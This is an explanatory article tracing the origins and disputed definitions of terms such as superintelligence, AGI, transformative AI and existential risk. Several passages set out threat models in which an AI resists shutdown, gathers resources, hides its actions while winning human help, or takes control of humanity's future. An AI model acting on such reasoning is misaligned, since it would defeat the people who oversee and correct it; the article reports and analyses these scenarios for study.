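# The terminology of existential risk from advanced AI: origins, definitions and disputes

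## Which terms make up this vocabulary, and what are they for?

People who debate whether advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, or take control of the future away from it, share a vocabulary of fewer than twenty core terms. Some are decades old. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" and an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. For a long time few people outside specialist circles used such words, but they now appear in newspapers, company prospectuses and statutes. In September 2026 a US executive order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" in federal documents.

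Each term names a kind of machine, a process by which machines become more capable, an outcome for humanity, or a remedy. When a term of one type applies, it doesn't follow that a term of another type does. For example, a machine could meet every definition of superintelligence and do no harm.

| Term | What it names | Meaning in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Machine | AI that can do most or all cognitive work about as well as humans; definitions differ |
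| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machine | Survey term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided |
| Transformative AI | Machine | AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Superintelligence | Machine | An intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Machine | A superintelligence that is an AI system |
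| Super Intelligence (SI) | Machine | The US executive branch's name, since September 2026, for everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence |
| Intelligence explosion | Process | A feedback loop in which machines design better machines, so that capability rises very fast |
| Loss of control | Outcome | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is very costly or impossible |
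| Global catastrophic risk | Outcome | A risk of very great harm worldwide, from which recovery may be possible |
| Catastrophic risk (in law) | Outcome | A risk above a statute's threshold of deaths or damage, usually far below extinction |
| Extinction risk | Outcome | The risk that all humans die |
| Existential risk | Outcome | A risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential |
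| Existential catastrophe | Outcome | The event itself, of which existential risk is the possibility |
| p(doom) | Outcome | A person's informal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe |
| Alignment | Remedy | Making an AI system pursue the goals or values its designers or users intend |
| AI safety | Remedy | The field that works on preventing harm from AI; in some usage, only catastrophic harm |

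A few rows don't fit neatly into one category. "Transformative AI" counts as a machine term, yet a system qualifies by its effect on the world. "Loss of control" can mean a stage on the way to disaster or the disaster itself. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in the journal *Science*, warns of an "irreversible loss of human control", using "irreversible" where other writers use "existential". The remedy terms also imply a view of what needs fixing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, object that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased software in law enforcement is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

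A single argument links the four kinds of term. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it roughly as follows. Designers cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI system, which is the problem that alignment research tries to solve. The system will probably adopt intermediate goals such as staying switched on and gathering resources, because these help with nearly any final goal. It may also improve its own abilities, with each improvement making the next one easier, in a process called an intelligence explosion. When people notice that something is wrong and try to shut the system down, it resists. If it is a superintelligence by then, it can anticipate their moves, and they have almost no chance of regaining control.

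Each step is open to dispute, so a person can accept that such a machine could be built and still doubt that it would lead to catastrophe. A person can also doubt the machine and still think AI could cause a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues describe another route, in which a small group misuses AI to make a deadly pathogen, which would not require AGI, let alone superintelligence.

### One sentence, several claims

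Someone who says that "advanced AI poses an existential risk" may mean that AI could kill every human being, leave people alive but permanently powerless, or cause a very large disaster, and the words alone rarely show which. Swoboda and colleagues found that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio apparently used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a single article, and that Aidan Gomez, an AI executive who criticises the focus on such risks, did the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses "existential risk" to cover everything "from loss of control to extinction". The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) points out that it can refer to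 the cause of an unwanted event or to the event's probability.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment from one another and from catastrophes that people recover from. It argues that evidence for one of these outcomes does not count as evidence for another.

In the strict sense, extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a catastrophe that left survivors would not count, even if it killed billions. Evidence of an extinction threat therefore has to show that the last survivors would die too. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes an attempt to find such evidence. His team of three tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which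 AI was conclusively an extinction threat, by considering nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Firing all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. A pathogen with 99.99 percent lethality would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand would be enough to eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

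Vermeer's team drew four requirements from these cases. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, be able to win human help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep operating after human society stopped supporting it. These requirements fit deliberate extermination better than extinction as a by-product, in which people lose the resources they live on without anything having set out to kill them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats this second kind of extinction as plausible.

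Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with disempowerment, and death tolls have little bearing on that. Humans could stay numerous and even rich while losing all say over where civilisation goes. The paper therefore looks at how far the economy, culture and the state depend on human participation. Labour has received around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 percent, so the economy has mostly consisted of people making things for other people. A state that taxes its citizens' work has a reason to heed them, and it would have much less reason if its revenue came from AI profits. If AI replaces people as workers and decision-makers, this dependence would weaken even if no machine seized power. Figures on labour's share of income or on the tax base could show such a drift, but not that it was permanent, which is the harder part of the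 claim to establish.

The disempowerment claim also needs a judgement about value. In his 2022 report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith includes a separate premise that permanently disempowering nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He grants that someone optimistic about the world those systems would build could reject it. Critics can also challenge the gradual scenarios on their own. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) does this with those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, which it treats as distinct from sudden takeover.

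The threshold for catastrophic risk is much lower than the threshold for existential risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Other proposed thresholds vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* cites one of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, now over 800 million people. Pandemics and wars have killed people on the lower of these scales, so analysts have precedents to reason from, but there is no precedent for humanity's extinction or permanent disempowerment.

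A little probability shows what goes missing when a speaker runs the claims together. Following Sienicki and Sienicki, let *E* stand for any of the permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment) and *C* for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

The product, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from it, covers the familiar scenario. The last term covers a permanent loss without such a catastrophe, chiefly through gradual disempowerment. A forecaster who calculates only the product has set the last term to zero, perhaps without noticing.

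### Stipulative and lexical definitions

When two people disagree about what "existential risk" means, it helps to know what kind of definition each is offering. In a stipulative definition, an author states how they will use a word, regardless of how others use it. A lexical definition, such as a dictionary entry, describes how people do use the word. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, lists both among seven kinds of definition.

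Evidence about usage can prove a lexical definition wrong, but it cannot refute a stipulation, because a stipulation involves no commitment to agree with earlier uses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains. Readers can still object that a stipulation is confusing or useless. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, stipulate that "alignment" is the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply it to societies as well as to software, so an economy can be misaligned. Someone who objects that alignment is a property of AI systems is describing a common usage, which does not refute their argument.

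Stipulating a definition makes some sentences true without telling us anything about the world. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. "Raimexes are rational" is then true by definition. Likewise, if superintelligence is defined as exceeding humans in nearly every domain, including strategic planning, then "a superintelligence would plan better than we do" is also true by definition. The definition doesn't settle whether anyone will build a superintelligence or what it would do.

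Many definitions in this field keep some central uses of a term and stipulate the rest for a particular purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this "explication". Swoboda and colleagues do this when they propose that existential risk should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. They admit that the philosophical literature uses the phrase more broadly, but defend the narrower meaning on the grounds that it matches what people in the AI debate mostly discuss. Under their definition, a world of healthy, prosperous and permanently powerless humans would no longer count as an existential catastrophe.

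### From coinage to statute

A term in this vocabulary typically becomes standard in four stages: someone coins it, someone defines it, others adopt it, and it enters reference works or law. The order can vary. I. J. Good coined and defined "ultraintelligent machine" at the same time, while other terms circulated for years before anyone defined them.

*New Words in the Mind* (Schmid, 2008) describes a similar process for ordinary words, with stages of creation, consolidation and establishing. When a word is first used, the context makes its meaning fairly clear. Other people then meet the word without that context, so its meaning becomes uncertain and may shift before it settles. Schmid has no separate stage for definition, since the inventors of most words never define them. Inventors of technical terms often do, but people don't always learn the definition along with the term, which would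 explain how the distinction between "existential" and "catastrophic" blurred.

Schmid also describes what linguists call hypostatization, in which having a word for something suggests that the thing exists. Nouns produce this effect more strongly than other parts of speech, and new words produce it as well as familiar ones. Science fiction relies on it when a novelist mentions a "hyperdrive" without explaining it and readers assume that there is one. "Superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" are also nouns, and writers used both long before they had any example to point to. This doesn't show that the ideas are wrong, but being comfortable with a word is poor evidence that the thing it names exists.

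This vocabulary can spread suddenly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with taking worries about existential risk from obscure blogs to the New York Times bestseller list. Wider attention did not automatically bring agreement on what the terms mean. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found the discourse fragmented. Many of the papers described AI beyond human control in terms of consciousness, sentience or similar mental states. Sienicki and Sienicki say the mechanisms of harm do not require such states.

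According to Merriam-Webster's *How a Word Gets Into the Dictionary*, a word qualifies when it is in frequent, widespread use and people agree on what it means. That commonly takes five to ten years, the Merriam-Webster editor Emily Brewster told Word Smarts, although "COVID-19" was added 34 days after it was coined. A statute can define a term for its own purposes without waiting for such agreement, and the definition binds everyone subject to the law, even if nobody else uses the term that way. So a dictionary entry is some evidence of agreement about a word, whereas a legal definition may be evidence only of what a government wanted. For example, "Super Intelligence" in the 2026 executive order covers ordinary AI systems that few earlier users of "superintelligence" would have called by that name.

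### Who supplied the words

Most of the terms came from four overlapping communities. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes transhumanists as believing that people should develop and use technologies that enhance human beings, with aims as ambitious as living indefinitely. The rationalist community tries to improve human reasoning and decision-making, and gathers around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, according to the EA Forum. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many give great weight to the long-term future. Academic AI researchers built the field's technical foundations, including the first artificial neural networks, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

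Researchers worried about existential risk created their own forums, prizes and career advice, somewhat separate from academia. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that the communities concerned with effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members have brought their vocabulary into the technology companies, universities and policy organisations where they now work.

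## Where did "superintelligence" come from, and what does it mean?

The word "superintelligence" is much older than the communities that now use it. Merriam-Webster's *superintelligence* entry dates the first known use to about 1822. According to Nerlich's *Superintelligence* (2024), a post on the University of Nottingham blog Making Science Public, that use referred to God. Nerlich uses the Oxford English Dictionary to trace the word's meaning from a "Divine Superintelligence" to spiritual or paranormal insight (from 1839) and then to great intellectual power of any kind (from about 1876).

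Writers began applying the word to machines much later. The earliest news article Nerlich found with the word, from 1977, is about Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*, in which a journalist controls world events with the help of a self-aware AI. In 1981 another article predicted a real debate about "creating superintelligence". By then, mathematicians had been discussing the idea under other names for decades.

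### Good's "ultraintelligent machine"

In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Turing's colleague I. J. Good described how this might happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow. He thought it could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

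In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine that had a small lizard's latent intelligence, then spending many times as much to match a baby's. A little more money would buy a "baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "explosive" scientific progress at that point, by which he meant far faster progress than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

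The version that people still quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few sentences, and the steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
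4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Much of the argument follows from Good's definition. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. But step 3 needs the machine to design something better than itself, which means outdoing whoever designed it. Good compares the machine with any one man, whereas teams build computers. A machine could be a better engineer than any person alive and still be worse than the thousands of people who produced it. A defender of the argument could plausibly reply that people would build many such machines and set them to work together, but that adds a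 premise to the argument.

Step 4 is weaker. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by one unit of ability, that machine's successor is better by half a unit, and the next by a quarter. If this pattern continues, every machine designs a better one forever, yet the total gain never exceeds two units, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. To get an explosion, Good needs the gains to hold up from one generation to the next and each generation to arrive quickly. In 1962 he had considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought the odds were against it, which is a much weaker claim than "unquestionably".

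B. V. Bowden, a contemporary of Good's, said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent machine. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

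Good's paper also opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine. His warning about docility is in tension with that claim, and writers sometimes leave the warning out. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, for example, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) end their quotation from Good just before it.

### Why "singularity" lost ground

The word "singularity" came into this debate through the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In 1958 Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept accelerating, as if towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life as people knew it could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at *x* = 0.

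In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence. He argued that technology would soon create such intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biology. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Vinge quoted Good's argument, including its proviso, but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

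By then "singularity" could mean runaway technological progress in general or the arrival of superhuman minds. Vinge added a third meaning when he called it a point where "our models must be discarded". This third meaning is a poor fit for research on risk because it marks the limit of prediction, and researchers want to work out what a very capable AI would probably do and how to prevent the worst of it.

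In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drops "singularity" because people had used it in so many senses and it had picked up techno-utopian associations. Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion", at least names a mechanism. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, uses Good's phrase and mentions "the Singularity" only as later authors' name for it, although the paper was written for the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

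"Superintelligence" names the product and leaves the process open. It could come from an explosion, or from decades of steady work.

### Bostrom's definitions of 1998 and 2014

Nick Bostrom's first definition of superintelligence appears in a draft dated December 10, 1997 (Bostrom, 1997), and in print in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. The intellect could run on a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

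The 2014 definition of a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Both definitions resemble Good's.

| Definition | Whom the intellect must surpass | By how much | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "any man however clever" | "far" | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "the best human brains" | "much" | "practically every field", with three examples |
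| Bostrom, 2014 | "humans" | "greatly" | "virtually all domains of interest" |

The standard of comparison became vaguer, since "humans" might mean typical people, the best individuals or everyone together. The test changed from being "smarter" to "cognitive performance", which is closer to something measurable. The named fields disappeared, so readers now have to decide which domains are "of interest".

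Bostrom defines the term in more than one way. Elsewhere in the book he describes superintelligences as outperforming "the best current human minds" across many very general domains, and, as the computer scientist Wilks (2019) points out, he concedes that this description is vague. The older definition is also still used. Nerlich introduces the 2014 book and then quotes the 1998 wording.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

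The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, two of which predate it. Vinge had called a mind that merely thinks faster than ours "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's experience would ever add up to a human insight. He thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Bostrom's *FAQ*, which Bostrom posted to a mailing list in August 1998, made the same distinction between weak and strong superintelligence and used the same example of a dog. A human mind copied onto a computer and run a thousand times faster would have a thousand times as many thoughts in a given period, and the outside world would seem a thousand times slower.

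In 2014 weak superintelligence became speed superintelligence, a system that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Strong superintelligence became quality superintelligence, a system at least as fast as a human mind and much better in quality, as human minds are compared with those of other animals. The new form, collective superintelligence, is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains.

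The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would finish only a little sooner than one. Collective intelligence does best where people can split a task into parts. Bostrom says the three forms differ in "direct reach". He thinks their "indirect reach" is the same, because each form could eventually create the others.

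Speed superintelligence is a slightly awkward fit for the general definition. An average person's mind running a thousand times faster would finish work sooner than anyone else, but might never have the idea behind a great theorem. Whether such a mind "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains depends on how much speed counts toward performance.

### Three cases

A chess program beats every human player by a wide margin, so it meets the "greatly" condition in Bostrom's definition, but "virtually all" excludes it, as he intended. He lists chess programs, calculators and bat sonar as examples of superhuman ability in narrow domains. For the exclusion to hold, "domains of interest" has to mean domains that people in general care about. If speakers could choose the domains, someone interested only in chess could call a chess program a superintelligence.

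A large company can design an airliner, which no individual can do. But in 1998 Bostrom argued that companies are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

By 2014, a group of smaller intellects could count as a superintelligence, so companies were no longer excluded for being groups. They were still excluded because a superintelligence had to outperform humans in "virtually all" domains, and companies do not. In the reading guide's example, if someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee may step in, but no faster than any other person would. The company's own thinking went into its procedures months or years earlier. The definition of collective superintelligence also rules out existing companies, because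 it requires a system to far outperform every current cognitive system, and those companies are themselves current cognitive systems.

The third case is harder because AI models in 2026 have settled famous open problems in mathematics while remaining weaker at other things. There is a good case that such a model "greatly" exceeds humans in mathematics, since the best human mathematicians had tried those problems and failed. Whether it does so in "virtually all domains of interest" depends on which domains interest the person judging. It may for someone interested mainly in mathematics and software, but it may not for someone who also cares about reading a social situation or making a wise decision with little information. The 1998 definition leaves less room for argument because it names general wisdom and social skills.

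Chilson and Schwitzgebel call uneven systems of this sort "savant" systems, a term they borrow from the philosopher Susan Schneider. They expect AI to stay uneven, and would give up the familiar progression from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. Their main objection is that nobody can sort all possible tasks into types, weight them and add up the results without making arbitrary choices. For any "Model X" that gives a system one score, they argue, an equally plausible "Model Y" would give it a very different one.

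I think that is right about any claim that a machine has *matched* human intelligence overall, but it does less damage to Bostrom's definition.

A system that beats people at every task is better overall however the tasks are weighted. The weights matter only because the word "virtually" allows exceptions, and someone has to judge whether those are minor.

### The best individual, or all of humanity?

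The definitions also differ on whom a superintelligence has to surpass. Under Good's "any man" and the "best human brains" of 1998, it has to surpass the best individual. The 2014 book also describes a higher threshold. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom imagines a system that reaches the human baseline, later equals the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and finally attains "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds that combined capability. In 1998, "strong superintelligence" had instead meant a mind of better quality.

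Nobody knows how far apart the two thresholds are, because human abilities don't simply add up. In the comments on the reading guide, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries.

Some members of the rationalist community now use "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is far smarter than humanity as a whole. They argue that people will keep calling weaker systems superintelligent, including ones that are very good at some coding tasks but unreliable elsewhere. They expect efforts to preserve the strong sense of a popular word to fail, and think a clumsier term is more likely to keep its meaning. They also think the distinction matters for safety, since people might be able to contain a machine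 that was only somewhat smarter than any one person.

Critics reply that the plain word already has the right meaning. Nobody called a calculator a superintelligence, they say, and they see no reason to give the term up to marketers. Others object that "overwhelming" describes an AI's strength relative to the world's defences. A system of moderate ability could overwhelm a badly defended world, and individual people have conquered large parts of the real one without being far cleverer than everyone around them. These critics prefer the term "takeover-capable" AI when takeover is the concern. They also want to distinguish an AI that nobody could control from one that could only build such an AI, because people can still try to stop the second from getting the resources it needs.

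It is also unclear what counts as one AI when many copies of a model work together. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or ...". A cautious approach would therefore compare all the machines that can cooperate with as much human intelligence as people can coordinate. By that measure, many copies together could pass the higher bar even if no single copy did, and machines could defeat a divided humanity without being smarter than all of it combined.

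## How do AGI, human-level AI and transformative AI differ from superintelligence?

Definitions of superintelligence require more than human ability, whether the comparison is with the best individual or with everyone together. "Human-level AI" and most uses of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) refer to AI at about the human level, while "transformative AI" is defined by a technology's effect on the world. These terms don't fit neatly on one scale with AGI some way below superintelligence, partly because the people who introduced them were interested in different things.

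### Two origins of "AGI"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud warned that self-replicating machines would let rival powers arm so fast that each would feel pressure to strike first. He thought advanced AI alone could lead to much the same danger.

Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. He did not require it to be conscious or resemble a brain, only to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Unlike people, a fully automated war machine would not get tired or resist being herded into senseless wars.

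Gubrud's phrase "rival or surpass" covers both human-level AI and superintelligence, and he doubted that the two would remain distinct for long. He argued that a computer able to reason like a person would never need a break, would have immediate access to fast processors and stored facts, and could be copied without another twenty years of schooling. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. He expected AI to develop in unfamiliar forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

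The phrase came into wider use only after others came up with it again. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel considered too controversial. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter in the book, dates from August 2002, when the book's main title was still "Real AI" but its subtitle already contained the new term.

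The editors wanted a contrast with what people now call "narrow AI", systems built for one kind of task. Voss mentions face recognition and expert systems, which are programs that apply stored specialist knowledge. Newcomers often told him that everyone in AI must be working on general intelligence. He thought very few were, and that specialisation had advantages. In his view, the chess computer Deep Blue would not have become champion if it had also needed to learn language and direct air traffic.

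The term "strong AI" already existed, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly the same thing as AGI. Goertzel objected to it for two reasons. It implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed insulting to their makers and wrong for Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. Philosophers also used the term for something else. In John Searle's work, "strong AI" is the view, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. A researcher can try to build a machine with broad abilities without taking a position on whether it would have a mind.

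The new term left open how capable the machine had to be. Goertzel describes the book as covering broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Voss, however, defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything in principle, so a system could qualify even if it had acquired little knowledge and few skills so far. He placed dogs partway along the same continuum as people and was building a prototype with roughly animal-level cognition. An AGI in his sense could fall far short of a human, let alone a superintelligence.

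### What the rival definitions measure

Most later definitions mention humans but measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts them by what counts as an achievement under each, such as performing tasks, replacing labour or learning efficiently.

"Human-level AI" is the term closest in meaning to superintelligence. The *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines it as an AI that "matches human capabilities in virtually every domain of interest". Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is more or less the same, with "greatly exceeds" in place of "matches". AI Impacts warns that people use "human-level AI" ambiguously. It defines AGI by range, as skill at intellectual tasks at least as varied as those a human can do. A system that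 could do everything people do, but rather badly, might therefore count as AGI but not as human-level AI.

Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that did an accountant's job well but cost ten times an accountant's salary would not qualify. This is a much higher bar than "human-level" suggests, because no human comes close to being the best worker at every task. But because the definition refers to "machines" in the plural, thousands of specialised machines could meet it together, even if none of them were generally intelligent.

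In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on consequences, so a superintelligence that its makers kept switched off would not qualify. A system that was good only at scientific research might qualify if it sped up discovery enough.

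OpenAI's charter also uses an economic definition, but one based on what AI can do, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a weaker standard than HLMI because it requires "most" instead of "every" and sets no condition on price. The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Counting jobs, hours or wages could give different answers, as could leaving out physical work.

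*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, rates a system's performance separately from its generality, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. A general system can be "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" or "superhuman". "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and the paper treats this level as the closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. It placed the leading language models of 2023 one level lower, at "emerging". A general system at the top level, "superhuman", is an artificial superintelligence, which has to outperform everyone, but not necessarily by the wide margin in Bostrom's definition.

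The most detailed proposal is *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues (2025), which defines AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a "well-educated adult". Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from over a century of test results. The test covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 percent of the score, and 100 percent signifies AGI. The tasks resemble those in tests for people, such as saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, finding a path through a maze, or recalling the gist of a story.

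| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

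GPT-5 is the latest model with a published score. Its total was more than double that of the model from two years earlier, but neither scored any points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this gap by giving models very long inputs, and that this approach does not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

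They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory and so have a kind of amnesia. Equal weights are only one reasonable choice, but because AGI requires full marks in every ability, the weights affect only how close to AGI a failing system appears to be. They say full marks represent mastery of all the tested abilities, not merely a college degree, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short too.

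### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that the company thought the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and quoted the definition in OpenAI's charter. But in Axios, Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported executives saying only that it *could* mark that moment.

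Astra can use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. It also produces finished documents and carries out multi-step tasks. It fits the definitions roughly as follows.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as human range (AI Impacts) | Probably | Whether there is any kind of intellectual task that people can do and it cannot |
| Human-level AI | Open to dispute | How well it does in its weakest domains |
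| HLMI | No | Whether people still do any task better or more cheaply than machines |
| Transformative AI | Not so far | What happens to the economy and society |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably, according to OpenAI | Whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and whether physical work counts |
| *Levels of AGI* | At least "emerging", with a good case for "competent" | On how many cognitive tasks it matches the median skilled adult |
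| *A Definition of AGI* | Not if it shares GPT-5's lack of long-term memory | Whether it can retain what it learns |

Filling in the whole table takes more than complete knowledge of Astra's abilities, because the HLMI row also depends on prices and the transformative AI row depends on some years of history. Even the rows about ability can give different answers. If Astra had full marks in nine of the ten abilities and none in memory storage, it would score 90 percent and fail, but an office manager who gave it a week's paperwork might still think the name applied.

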